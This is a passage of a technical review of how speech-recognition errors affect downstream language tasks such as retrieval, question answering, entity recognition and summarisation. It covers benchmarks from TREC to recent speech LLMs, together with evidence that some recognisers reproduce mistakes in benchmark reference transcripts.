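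When four people who spoke English daily but not as their first language read out 700 of the same questions, the WER rose to 39.6%. The dense retriever found an answer in its top five results for 16.6% of these recordings, compared with 38.9% for the same 700 questions in the synthetic voice. Results from a clear synthetic voice can therefore be far better than those real users would get. The test changed the accent along with the kind of voice, so it does not show that human speech is always this much harder. In *SpeechDPR* (2024), which covers spoken questions and spoken passages, a cascade's retrieval also worsened badly as the WER of the question rose.

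Searching for spoken documents with written queries gave almost the opposite result two decades earlier. *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track* (Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees, 2000) describes a yearly test of this that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 1997 at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The 1999 test had 557 hours of broadcast news, divided into 21,754 stories, and 49 queries such as "How and where is nuclear waste stored in New Mexico?". Systems were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant stories are nearer the top of the list and has a maximum of 1.

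AT&T's system, the best on both kinds of text, scored 0.560 on human transcripts and 0.554 on the output of a recogniser with a word error rate (WER) of 27.5%. Four teams ran their systems on transcripts from several recognisers. On average, each extra ten points of WER lowered the score by only 0.016.

The human transcripts in that test were mostly closed captions and other quick commercial transcripts, with error rates of 7.5% for radio and 14.5% for television. The comparison therefore understates the gap between recogniser output and a perfect transcript. The first TREC test, in 1997, used better human transcripts, with an estimated 3–4% of words wrong, and had similar results. The leading system ranked the right story first for 78.7% of 47 queries using human transcripts and for 76.6% using its own recogniser, a difference of one query. With another recogniser, which got half of all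 words wrong, the figure was 63.8%.

In the 1998 test, AT&T's system did better on recogniser output than on human transcripts, but AT&T had added related words from newswire stories of the same period to the recogniser's transcripts only. Comparing the two scores can therefore mislead, because they come from different search methods as well as different transcripts.

The table puts the pairs with published scores in order of relative loss.

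| Task and measure | What the recogniser transcribed | WER | Clean text | Transcript | Relative loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding news stories (average precision) | Broadcast stories | 27.5% | 0.560 | 0.554 | 1% | Garofolo and colleagues |
| Sentiment (F1) | Interview clips | 9–11% | 66.8 | 65.5 | 2% | Shon and colleagues |
| Tracking a tourist's wishes (F1) | The tourist's turns | 24.1% | 48.6 | 43.2 | 11% | Kim and colleagues |
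| Named entities (F1) | Parliamentary speeches | 9–11% | 81.4 | 71.8 | 12% | Shon and colleagues |
| Answering written questions (F1) | Encyclopaedia passages | 22.7% | 74.5 | 55.4 | 26% | Li and colleagues |
| Finding an answer in the top five passages (%) | Google questions | 20.7% | 66.3 | 41.9 | 37% | Sidiropoulos and colleagues |
| Ranking the right passage highly (reciprocal rank, %) | Bing questions | 34.3% | 28.7 | 12.1 | 58% | Sidiropoulos and colleagues |

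The benchmarks use different measures, so the ranking of the losses matters more than the exact percentages. WER does not explain that ranking, since the news search lost 1% at a WER of 27.5%, while entity recognition lost 12% at less than half that WER.

### Repetition, context and query length

Garofolo and colleagues suggested that search still worked on news transcripts despite recognition errors because news stories repeat their key words. If a recogniser gets 27.5% of words wrong at random, a word that occurs once is lost 27.5% of the time, but a word that occurs four times is lost in all four places only 0.6% of the time. They also warned that because one wrong word could ruin the outcome in question answering or spoken queries, the result might not carry over to those tasks, and later benchmarks showed that it did not.

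Repetition cannot help when the recogniser gets the same word wrong every time. In 1999 about 2.5% of the spoken words were missing from the standard recogniser's vocabulary, so it could never transcribe them correctly. In such cases, related words in the same story can help. Allan, in *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech*, gives the example of a story about an earthquake, which will probably also contain "quake", "tremor" and "aftershock", so a query of several words can still match it even if the recogniser gets "earthquake" wrong. Errors in names did more harm than errors in other words, which fits this account. In the 1998 TREC test, the error rate on names predicted search results slightly better than the overall WER did, with an average correlation of 0.91 against 0.87.

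If redundancy is the explanation, recognition errors should do more harm in queries than in documents, and the most harm in short queries. Allan reports two experiments by another research group that tested this with spoken queries and written documents. The table shows how much precision, the share of top-ranked documents that are relevant, fell when the recogniser's transcript of the query replaced a correct one.

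| Length of spoken query | WER about 25% | WER about 33% | WER about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 words | −11% | −9% | −13% |
| 10–15 words | −34% | −41% | −53% |
| 5–8 words | −32% | −39% | −57% |
| 2–4 words | −38% | −46% | −61% |

The results support the prediction, but the largest difference, between queries of 15 and 50 words, is between two experiments that used different documents and different cut-offs for precision. In the experiment on shorter queries, those of 2–4 words lost the most at every error rate, but those of 5–8 words lost about as much as those of 10–15. Questions to voice assistants are usually closer in length to the shortest queries in the table.

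A longer transcript reduces the effect of recognition errors only if the extra words help determine the answer. A search for stories about air crashes can use nearly every sentence in a relevant story. The passages in *Spoken SQuAD* are also long enough to make their topic clear, but a question about one of them often depends on a phrase that occurs only once. The same is true of finding a name in a parliamentary speech.

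Allan also describes a 1998 evaluation in which systems organised about 13,000 news stories. Recognition errors had almost no effect on grouping stories by event, as redundancy would predict. They had a substantially greater effect on spotting the first story about a new event, which redundancy does not easily explain, because that task also compares whole stories. The loss was still very small compared with the number of mistakes the systems made anyway. Allan suspects that the task is so difficult that recognition errors change which settings work best, and that more and better training data might close the gap.

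### Speech LLMs in Persian

The more recent *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) has sixteen Persian tasks for speech LLMs. Unlike the earlier benchmarks, it gives a model either the recording or the correct text, because speech LLMs take in audio directly and do not pass a transcript to a separate text model. The table shows results for Qwen3-Omni-30B, the strongest open model tested, which had an average WER of 36% when transcribing Persian. Translation scores use COMET, an automatic measure of how well a translation preserves the meaning of the source. The last column gives the correlation between the error rate on an item and success at the task, averaged over five open models.

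| Task | Average recording | Text | Audio | Correlation with WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the intent of a command | 3.0 s | 0.79 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Named entities | 3.3 s | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Translation, Persian to English | 5.4 s | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| Translation, English to Persian | 5.7 s | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.22 |
| General multiple-choice questions | 6.3 s | 0.59 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
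| Questions on Wikipedia passages | 28.7 s | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.11 |
| Questions on short stories | 36.6 s | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.04 |

Performance again fell most on short commands and names, and less on long passages with multiple-choice questions. Among the passages, the drop was more than twice as large for the short stories, which were chosen to be new to the model, as for the Wikipedia material. The Wikipedia material may have been in the model's training data, which would have let it answer some questions without relying on the recording.

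Translation scores dropped by 0.03 when the input was English speech instead of text, and by 0.24 when it was Persian speech. Since the model translated written text almost equally well in both directions, it probably processes spoken English much better than spoken Persian. When the researchers supplied the Persian text along with the recording, the score returned to 0.83. The loss in one language is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in another, even with the same model and task.

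Qwen3-Omni identified the metre of Persian poetry correctly 20% of the time from recitations and 10% from text, reversing the usual result. Persian script leaves out short vowels, so a written verse does not fully record its metre. Always choosing the most common metre would have scored 12%, so the model had only begun to learn the skill, but the theory of lost information does predict a higher score from recitations.

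These scores are not a reliable guide to the best current systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.79 on intents from audio, equal to Qwen3-Omni's score from text. But the researchers tested Gemini on only 100 items and did not publish a corresponding text score.

Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues also asked whether a model failed on the same recordings it transcribed badly. Across the five open models, the correlation between WER and the intent score was −0.99, but five is a small sample, and a better model tends to be better at everything. Within a model, the link was much weaker. The strongest correlation, −0.29 for translation from Persian, corresponds to only about 8% of the variation between items.

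The item-by-item figures probably make the link look weaker than it is. The researchers capped each item's WER at 100%, and two of the five models had a median WER of 100% on the benchmark's transcription test. If the other recordings were as hard for them, about half of the items would have the same WER, leaving little variation for a correlation. WER also gives trivial and serious errors the same weight.

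A correlation between recognition errors and task scores across items can also overstate the harm the errors cause. In the 1997 TREC test, stories with many recognition errors were harder to find even in the human transcripts, possibly because their language was more complex. Supplying the correct text for the same item avoids this problem. In the quarter of recordings that the Persian models transcribed worst, adding the correct text raised the intent score by 42 points, compared with 22 points in the quarter they transcribed best.

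## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of recognition error

A paired benchmark usually measures accuracy at only two error rates. To measure it at more, researchers run the same text model on the output of many recognisers, or add increasing amounts of noise to the recordings. They can also correct the errors in only some kinds of word, which tests whether the kind of error matters as well as the number.

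Accuracy usually falls fairly steadily as recognition errors increase, by roughly 0.5% to 2% of its clean-text value for each percentage point of word or character error rate. Errors in names tend to reduce accuracy more than other errors do, so a model can perform quite differently on two transcripts with the same word error rate.

### Early measurements of the slope

The figure of 0.7 points of F1 lost per point of WER comes from a 1998 evaluation of broadcast-news recognisers. Miller and colleagues ran IdentiFinder on the output of every recogniser in the evaluation and found that F1 fell almost linearly as WER rose. Two other name finders, one of which used hand-written rules, lost accuracy at about the same rate. The loss therefore seems to have depended more on the transcripts than on the name finder.

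Recognisers of the time got about 14–28% of words wrong on broadcast news, so the line is less reliable at the lower error rates common today. IdentiFinder scored 90.5 on a human transcript and 82.2 on one with a WER of 15%, a loss of 0.55 points per point of WER. Miller and colleagues suggested that the first errors may do less harm than later ones, but the first errors did more harm in their tests on scanned newspaper text. F1 fell from 95.3 to 92.5 when the scanning software got 2.7% of words wrong, about one point per point of WER, and then fell more slowly, to 82.5 at 19.1%.

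At a WER of 15%, the entity-survival model predicts that a recogniser will lose 15% of one-word names and 28% of two-word names, but IdentiFinder's F1 fell by only 9%. Clustered errors could explain part of the difference.

Makhoul and colleagues found a relative loss of about twice the WER, or 30% at a WER of 15%, which looks like the prediction for two-word names. But they used value scores, which can penalise a wrong name twice. If a system marks "Austin" where the speaker said "Boston", it has missed one entity and invented another. If it does this with 15% of the entities and gets the rest right, its F1 is 85, but a value score that penalises both mistakes in full is 70. The losses behind the two slopes may therefore be more similar than they seem. The model also predicts that relations should lose more than entities, because each relation needs two entities, but Makhoul and colleagues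 reported about the same relative loss for both.

Extra training text and lists of known names both helped less as recognition errors increased. Doubling IdentiFinder's training text raised F1 by 1.8 points on human transcripts and by 1.5 points at a WER of 15%. Adding the lists raised F1 by 1.0 point on human transcripts and by 0.3 points at a WER of 15%. Miller and colleagues suspect that more training text helps mainly by adding rare names, which cannot help if the recogniser gets those names wrong.

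### Meetings with added noise

Shapira and colleagues built a pipeline that produces such curves for any set of transcripts. A speech synthesiser reads the reference transcript aloud, and a program then adds echo and office noise at five levels, with SNRs from 10 dB (speech louder than noise) to −10 dB (noise louder than speech). Whisper's small English model transcribes the clean recording and the five noisy ones. Together with the reference transcript, this gives seven versions of each conversation, with WERs from 0 to about 0.9.

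The researchers tested four LLMs from 2024 or earlier on three tasks: summarising meetings or answering broad queries about them, answering factual questions about court cases and interviews, and labelling single utterances by function, such as "statement" or "yes/no question".

To compare the curves, the researchers defined a noise-toleration point, the lowest WER at which the top of a score's 95% confidence interval falls to the bottom of the interval for the reference transcript. For summaries, this point averaged about 0.2, ranging from 0.07 for Llama-3-8B to 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini.

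A model can lose accuracy well before this point. If each interval extends m points either side of the score, and the score falls by s points per point of WER, then

toleration point = 2m ÷ s

If each score has a margin of 5 points and scores fall by half a point per point of WER, the model appears to tolerate a WER of 20%. Four times as many test items would roughly halve the margins and lower the toleration point to 10%, although the model would be just as sensitive to errors. Requiring the intervals to separate is also stricter than an ordinary significance test, since for two independent scores with equal margins it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. The scores here come from the same items, so a test that compared them item by item could probably detect even smaller losses.

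The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of model. In the table, "fuzzy match" gives credit for answers that nearly match the correct one, ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and macro F1 gives each label equal weight. A dash means the score never fell detectably.

| Task and measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
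| Summaries, judged in pairs | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | – | 0.49 | 0.53 | – |
| Questions, fuzzy match | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Questions, F1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Utterance labels, macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

On the factual questions, GPT-4o-mini's toleration point was a WER of 0.21 by one measure and 0.05 by another. Weak models can also appear tolerant of errors. Mistral and Llama-3, which had to process most conversations in pieces, answered fewer questions correctly overall than the two better models but had higher toleration points. All four models were poor at labelling utterances, and Shapira and colleagues say this explains the high toleration points on that task.

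The WERs may be higher than usual scoring would give. The researchers separated punctuation marks from words before counting errors, so they apparently counted the marks as words.

The summary scores also do not show which model wrote the best summaries. A judge, itself GPT-4o-mini, compared only summaries that the same model had written from different versions of a meeting, so the scores show how consistently noise worsened a model's summaries. They do not support the paper's statement that GPT-4o-mini outperforms the other models at low noise and falls behind them at high noise.

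### Repairing one kind of word at a time

Shapira and colleagues also used the reference transcripts to separately correct nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, all four together (content words), all other words, and named entities. In one example, the recogniser had turned "employers" into "lawyers" and "a few weeks or months" into "the new songs". Correcting only the nouns restored "employers", "weeks" and "months" but left the wrong verb form "seen" elsewhere in the passage.

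Their cleaning-effectiveness score compares the improvement with the amount of correction it took:

effectiveness = (score after repair − score before) ÷ score on the reference transcript ÷ √(fall in WER)

They average this over the noise levels. The paper's printed formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would make improvements negative, but the text says higher is better.

Suppose a model scores 50 on the reference transcript and 40 on a noisy one. If repairing the names raises the score to 44 and lowers the WER by 0.04, the effectiveness is 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.40. If repairing all content words raises the score to 47 but lowers the WER by 0.16, the effectiveness is 0.14 ÷ 0.4 = 0.35. Repairing names is more effective by this measure because it takes fewer corrections, even though repairing all content words raises the score more.

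On factual questions, repairing names was most effective for all four models on all three scoring measures. On summaries judged in pairs, it ranked first for three models but fifth of seven for Llama-3.1, for which repairing nouns ranked first. On summaries scored with ROUGE-1, its effectiveness was slightly negative for three of the four models. The paired judgements may be a better guide than ROUGE-1, because names can matter to a reader without changing many of the words in a summary.

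The pattern was different for labelling utterances. Repairing names helped GPT-4o-mini more than any other repair did, but it did not help the other three models. Two of those three did best when the researchers repaired words outside the four content classes. Those words include "what" and "or", which can show that an utterance is a question, whatever its subject.

Comparing transcripts with the same WER gives the clearest evidence that the kind of error matters. Repairing the content words in the noisiest meetings reduced the WER from about 0.9 to about 0.4. The judge much preferred GPT-4o-mini's summaries of these repaired transcripts to those of unrepaired transcripts with a WER of about 0.4. The errors left after repair were nearly all in words such as "the" and "of", which are usually not needed for a summary.

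### Korean questions in increasing noise

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, passed only the questions through a speech recogniser. They used a synthetic voice to read 1,500 questions about encyclopaedia passages, excluding questions with digits or special characters, and added noise at seven levels. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the audio, and four LLMs then answered each question, given the correct written passage. The table shows their F1 scores, with the CER of the questions in brackets.

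| Model | Correct text | No noise (3%) | +5 dB (7%) | 0 dB (11%) | −5 dB (26%) | −10 dB (50%) | Share kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.556 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.666 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.808 | 0.718 | 0.586 | 67% |

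The models kept more than half of their F1 even when half of the characters in the questions were wrong. The intact passage probably helped, since it limits the possible answers. On average, each point of CER lowered the score by about 0.3% of its clean-text value when there was no noise and by about 0.65% in the heaviest noise. This fits Miller's suggestion that the first errors do less harm, although points of CER are not directly comparable with points of WER.

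Jung and Choi conclude that all the models lose accuracy in similar proportion, and that the loss therefore comes mainly from information missing from the transcript. The losses are similar down to −5 dB, where the models kept 81–84% of their clean-text scores. At −10 dB they kept 63–71%, so the claim of similar losses is only roughly right there. With 1,500 questions, the five-point difference between the two Qwen models is probably not due to chance. The larger Qwen model kept more of its score, but model strength doesn't explain the whole ranking, because SOLAR had the lowest score on clean text and kept the largest share of it.

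The second part of the conclusion is plausible but needs a test with matched training, because the same misrecognised words may simply be rare or absent in the training data of all four models. A speech LLM did better on the same recordings, so the audio contained information that the cascade did not use.

#### Errors of a single character

A Korean character usually represents a whole syllable, and many words of Chinese origin are built from single syllables that have their own meanings, so one wrong character can change the subject of a question. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts that differed from the original question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 was 0.647 on these transcripts, compared with 0.819 on the correct text of the full set.

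The 17-point difference may overstate the harm, because questions with unusual names are harder to transcribe and may also be harder to answer. The researchers do not give a score for the correct text of the same 1,206 cases. F1 was 0.643 when the wrong character was in a content word and 0.677 when it was in a grammatical particle, but there were only 150 particle errors, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

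#### Warning the model about errors

The researchers also told the models in the prompt that the question came from a recogniser and might contain errors, and asked them to infer what the speaker meant. F1, averaged over the seven noise levels, rose by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B but fell by 0.2 for EXAONE, 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 for SOLAR. The added text does not identify which word is wrong, so a model may discount a correct word as readily as an incorrect one. The researchers tried only one wording, and stronger current models might make better use of it.

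### Back-transcription and real recordings

Both noise experiments used synthetic speech, which lets researchers test a text model without recording anyone. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023) call the basic procedure back-transcription in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*. They turn a written sentence into synthetic speech, transcribe the audio, and run the same text model on the original and the transcript. The dataset's existing labels are used for both versions.

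They applied it to 2,974 English commands for a voice assistant, using Whisper and two synthesisers. Separate models based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, identified what the user wanted (the intent) and the details of the request, such as a time or a name (the slots). Intent accuracy fell from 88% to 82–84%, and slot F1 from 0.80 to 0.61.

The slot loss is 24% of the original score. Whisper's WER was 11–12% on synthetic versions of a closely related set of commands, so the loss is again about twice the WER. Some of the most harmful changes were correctly recognised words written in an unfamiliar form, such as "pm" without full stops and "1" for "one", so misrecognised words don't account for all of the loss.

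The fall in accuracy also does not reflect every change in a model's answers. With one synthesiser, 176 intents went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, for the net fall of about five points. A further 36 changed from one wrong intent to another, which does not change accuracy but could affect a later program that acts on the intent.

Kubis and colleagues then looked for the changes in wording that best predicted a change in the model's answer. Of the 20 most predictive changes for each synthesiser, 14 to 16 were not among the 20 most frequent. "Ollie" for "Olly" was the most frequent change with one synthesiser but was not among the most predictive, while the rarer "max" for "macs" was.

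#### How closely synthetic speech matches real speech

To check the method, Kubis and colleagues compared synthetic commands with recordings of more than a hundred people speaking the same commands in homes and offices. Whisper's WER was 16.3% on the real recordings and 11–12% on the synthetic ones. Most of the researchers' robustness scores measure the share of changed transcripts that leave the model's answer intact. The robustness scores for real and synthetic speech differed by 0.03 on average and by no more than 0.08. They concluded that synthetic speech can stand in for recordings.

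The robustness scores leave out commands that the recogniser transcribed perfectly, so they measure how much harm an imperfect transcript does, not how often transcripts are imperfect. Synthetic speech seems to reproduce the harm reasonably well, but the higher WER on real recordings suggests that it underestimates the frequency. The underestimate can be much larger for other speakers, as in the search experiment with non-native speakers.

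The synthesiser also caused some of the changes. An annotator listened to a sample of the changed commands and judged 14–16% of the recordings to be closer to the transcript than to the original text. In those cases the recogniser had probably transcribed a mispronounced word as it sounded.

A curve of accuracy against WER should apply to real speech better than a curve of accuracy against noise, because the same noise level may produce more errors with real speakers. Even the WER curve leaves out some causes of error. Shapira and colleagues used one synthetic voice for everyone in a meeting, with no overlapping speech. People talking over one another could cause longer gaps in the transcript than office noise does.

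### Word error rate as a predictor

The straight line Miller's team found suggests that WER predicts task accuracy well, at least across a wide range of error rates. WER is less useful for choosing between recognisers that make different kinds of error. In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) showed this with 469 requests for travel information. They tested the same recogniser with an ordinary language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and with a language model designed to find the parts of a request. They repeated the test with a slower recogniser trained on this kind of speech.

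| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Wrong type of request | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Built for the task | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on travel requests | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on travel requests | Built for the task | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (correct transcript) | – | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial recogniser, the task-specific model had a WER 46% higher than the ordinary model's but made fewer errors of both kinds. Its recognition errors tended to be in connecting words rather than important ones. For example, it changed "that flies from Memphis" to "the flights from Memphis", which keeps the departure city. The ordinary model changed "Alaska airlines" to "last the airlines", which loses the airline.

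With the better recogniser, the advantage on slots nearly disappeared, but the advantage on request types remained. The task-specific model also made mistakes of its own, such as transcribing "New York City area" as "New York City Arizona" and treating Arizona as a destination detail. Wang and colleagues used the same model to interpret all the transcripts, so the transcripts it produced may have suited it unusually well. With each language model, the recogniser with the lower WER always gave better results on the task.

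A more recent experiment found similar results for LLMs. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, proposed an "answer error rate" as an alternative to WER. One LLM writes questions from the reference transcript, a second answers them once from the reference and once from the recogniser's output, and a third judges whether the two answers agree. The answer error rate is the share of questions for which they differ. The experiment tested five sizes of Whisper and two versions of wav2vec 2.0 on three collections of speech.

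| Speech | WER | Answer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.8–8.7% | 25–30% |
| Other read sentences (FLEURS) | 5.6–20.5% | 15–25% |
| Parliamentary speech (VoxPopuli) | 17.8–44.1% | 43–47% |

The audiobooks had the lowest WERs but not the lowest answer error rates. Pulikodan and colleagues take such results as evidence that WER misses errors in important words. However, an LLM can give different answers to the same text, especially if the question is vague, and the researchers do not report how often that happened. Among the Whisper models, the answer error rate rose by about one point per point of WER on both kinds of read speech. If those trends continued down to a WER of zero, about 21% of answers would still differ on the audiobooks and 8% on the other sentences. Much of the difference between the two collections may therefore come from the questions and the judge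 rather than recognition errors.

Comparisons within one collection avoid most of that problem. On the FLEURS sentences, the smaller wav2vec model had a WER of 20.5% and an answer error rate of 23.9%. The smallest Whisper model had a lower WER, 14.8%, but a slightly higher answer error rate, 24.8%. Ranking the Whisper models by WER gave the same order as ranking them by answer error rate, but the two rankings differed when the wav2vec models were included.

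Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, found an even weaker link between WER and task performance with human readers. They gave 98 people 25 minutes to find the decisions made in a recorded meeting. Each participant saw a summary made of utterances from either the reference transcript or the output of one of four recognisers with average WERs of 27–49%. The correlation between WER and the participants' scores was 0.017.

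This is weak evidence about text models, because the participants could play the recording whenever the transcript was unclear, and some were better than others at finding decisions. Favre and colleagues trained a program to predict which decisions a participant would find, and its predictions were much better than those based on WER alone. But its most useful information was the identity of the participant, the meeting and the decision. They also cite an earlier study of dialogue systems that found a strong link between WER and whether users completed their tasks.

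Other alternatives to WER try to measure the damage to meaning directly. *Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure for voice assistants that compares a language model's numerical representations of the transcript and the reference. Such a measure should give little weight to writing "the flights" for "that flies", but it might underrate the harm of writing "Austin" for "Boston", because the two cities appear in similar contexts.

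Pasad found that the share of names the recogniser gets entirely right did not reliably predict F1 for named entities either. Cascades usually transcribed speech more accurately than models that found entities directly from audio, even when the cascades had lower F1. The share of correct names reflects the entities a system misses because of recognition errors, but not false ones, such as the "Paris" that came from "perishables" in the earnings calls.

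## Observations of systems in use

Speech from real callers and patients combines accents, poor phone lines, unusual names and interruptions. Experiments with synthetic voices leave out most of these. Several teams have measured how often speech recognisers fail on such speech. There is much less evidence of how those failures affect the NLP models that process the transcripts, because a working service seldom has an accurate transcript to compare with its own.

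### Error rates on real calls

Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, tested three commercial recognisers on 50 calls to call centres, which contained 2.2 hours of speech at telephone quality. Two professional annotators wrote the reference transcripts. The team also ran the recognisers on two public collections of telephone speech, with these WERs:

| Speech | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 | Recogniser 3 | Best published result |
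|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 11.6% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 5% |
| CallHome | 17.7% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 9% |
| Call-centre calls | 17.9% | 19.2% | 16.5% | – |

On the public collections, the commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors as the best research systems. The team gives two reasons. Researchers usually give a recogniser one stretch of speech at a time, but this test used five-minute chunks in which the recogniser had to find the speech. Research systems also tend to learn from other recordings in the same collection which words are likely.

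Error rates on the call-centre calls were only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than on CallHome. Much of the gap between published and practical error rates therefore seems to come from the test conditions, and little from anything peculiar to customer calls. Error rates varied with the subject, from 14–17% for one type of insurance to 21–22% for travel bookings. The researchers link the high rates to the dates, prices and names in those calls.

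For legal reasons they could not release the calls or name the recognisers, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Private recordings can also lack an independent reference transcript. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) reports WERs of 38–47% for three recognisers on 72 excerpts from Saudi call-centre recordings. For 33 of the excerpts, the reference was a commercial recogniser's draft that the human checker had left unchanged. Cohere's recogniser had a WER 9.6 points lower than the researchers' own on the full set, but only 5.4 points lower on those 33. The unchanged drafts may belong to easier recordings, or the checker may have missed errors in them, and the scores are consistent with either.

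Company earnings calls are public, so researchers can study them openly. Del Rio and colleagues tested speech recognisers on the 44 calls from 2020 in *Earnings-21*. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Speechmatics had word error rates of 15.8–17.8%, while an open-source recogniser trained only on audiobooks had a rate of 48.8%. The researchers' employer, the transcription company Rev, also had two recognisers in the test, and their ranking relative to each other depended on a single recording. That recording had poor sound and several speakers with strong accents, and many of the recognisers left out long sections of it. Long omissions were also common in technology companies' calls, where they could account for over 40% of the errors in a file.

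Newer recognisers do better on this kind of speech. Parakeet had a WER of 6.4% on calls from late 2025, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That is well under half the 2021 figures, although the calls and scoring rules differ. Jiang and colleagues measured a WER of about 10.3% for Parakeet on a few calls from biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, so an average over all industries can understate the error rate for a company with a specialised vocabulary.

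The choice of recogniser also matters in live products, which may need a small, fast one. *SigmaCollab* (2025) describes a prototype assistant that used one of the smallest versions of Whisper and averaged a WER of 20.2% per session. The program that detected speech also missed some speech and mistook some noise for speech, and these errors added up to 12.4% of the true speaking time.

### Which words recognisers get wrong

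Del Rio's team also calculated the WER separately for each type of named entity in the 2020 earnings calls.

| Words scored | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Speechmatics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 17.8% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Dates | 9.8% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Times | 10.0% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Ordinals ("first") | 7.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Organisations | 35.9% | 39.9% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
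| Facilities (such as airports) | 40.7% | 40.0% | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| People | 48.2% | 46.6% | 45.2% | 51.7% |
| Average for entities | 30.4% | 28.8% | 20.7% | 28.8% |

Recognisers got about half of the words in people's names wrong, roughly three times their overall error rate, but did better than average on dates and times. Del Rio and colleagues suggest that dates are easier because they follow regular patterns and occur often in training data, whereas names are varied and often rare. The scoring also lowered the error rate for dates by accepting both "2021" and "twenty twenty one". Tests of entity recognition on the same calls suggest that a text model trained on written dates may not handle both forms.

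Microsoft and Speechmatics had nearly the same overall WER, but Microsoft's average for entities was 8 points lower. A company that needed names and dates from its calls would have had good reason to prefer Microsoft, which the overall WER would not have shown. The figures are from 2021, and all four companies may have improved their products since then.

Rare names are still difficult for voice agents, which talk to callers and record their details. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests current agents with simulated callers and counts a success only if the agent gets an item exactly right in all three attempts. Agents succeeded on 46.7% of phone numbers, 3.3% of invented names and 1.7% of medications. Unlike a program that reads transcripts of finished calls, an agent can ask the caller to spell a word. When the simulated callers mispronounced words, success hardly changed, but requests for spelling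 rose by 24 percentage points and calls took 26 seconds longer.

### Benchmark transcripts that contradict the audio

Some recognisers score well on public benchmarks partly by reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice AI company, tested eleven open recognisers for this in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026). They mainly used VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain many errors.

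The study looked for errors in the reference transcripts by running four recognisers that transcribe sounds accurately and flagging each place where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. It found 1,113 errors, which affected 40% of the test clips and about 3% of the reference words. In a checked subset, human annotators had marked 93% of the flagged errors. Because the four recognisers were also among the eleven under test, each was assessed using the other three.

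*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, lists each recogniser's output for a clip in which the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference transcript omits "Thank you". Models from Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Boson AI, and two from NVIDIA, also omitted those words. Whisper large-v3, Qwen3-ASR, Voxtral, Kimi-Audio and Moonshine included them.

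Across all the flagged errors, the six models that omitted the thanks reproduced the wrong reference 18–30% of the time, while the other five did so at most 10% of the time. Those six also had the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4–5.8%, compared with 6.5% or more for the rest.

These models can recognise the missing words. When a speech synthesiser read the sentence in the cloned voice of someone who spoke in the parliament in June 2026, after the models' training had ended, five of the six models wrote "thank you". All eleven did so when the sentence was read in a generic synthetic voice. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the original VoxPopuli clips also sharply reduced the copying in five of the six models. The sound of a benchmark recording therefore seems to make the models reproduce the benchmark's wording.

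Two further tests support this. When numbers were silenced in the recordings, the strongest models still wrote the right number in up to about 40% of LibriSpeech examples. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, but several models guessed less accurately on audiobooks recorded in 2026 by new readers. The other test used "anyone" and "any one", which sound the same and both occur in LibriSpeech's reference transcripts. Eight of the eleven models matched the reference spelling more often than chance.

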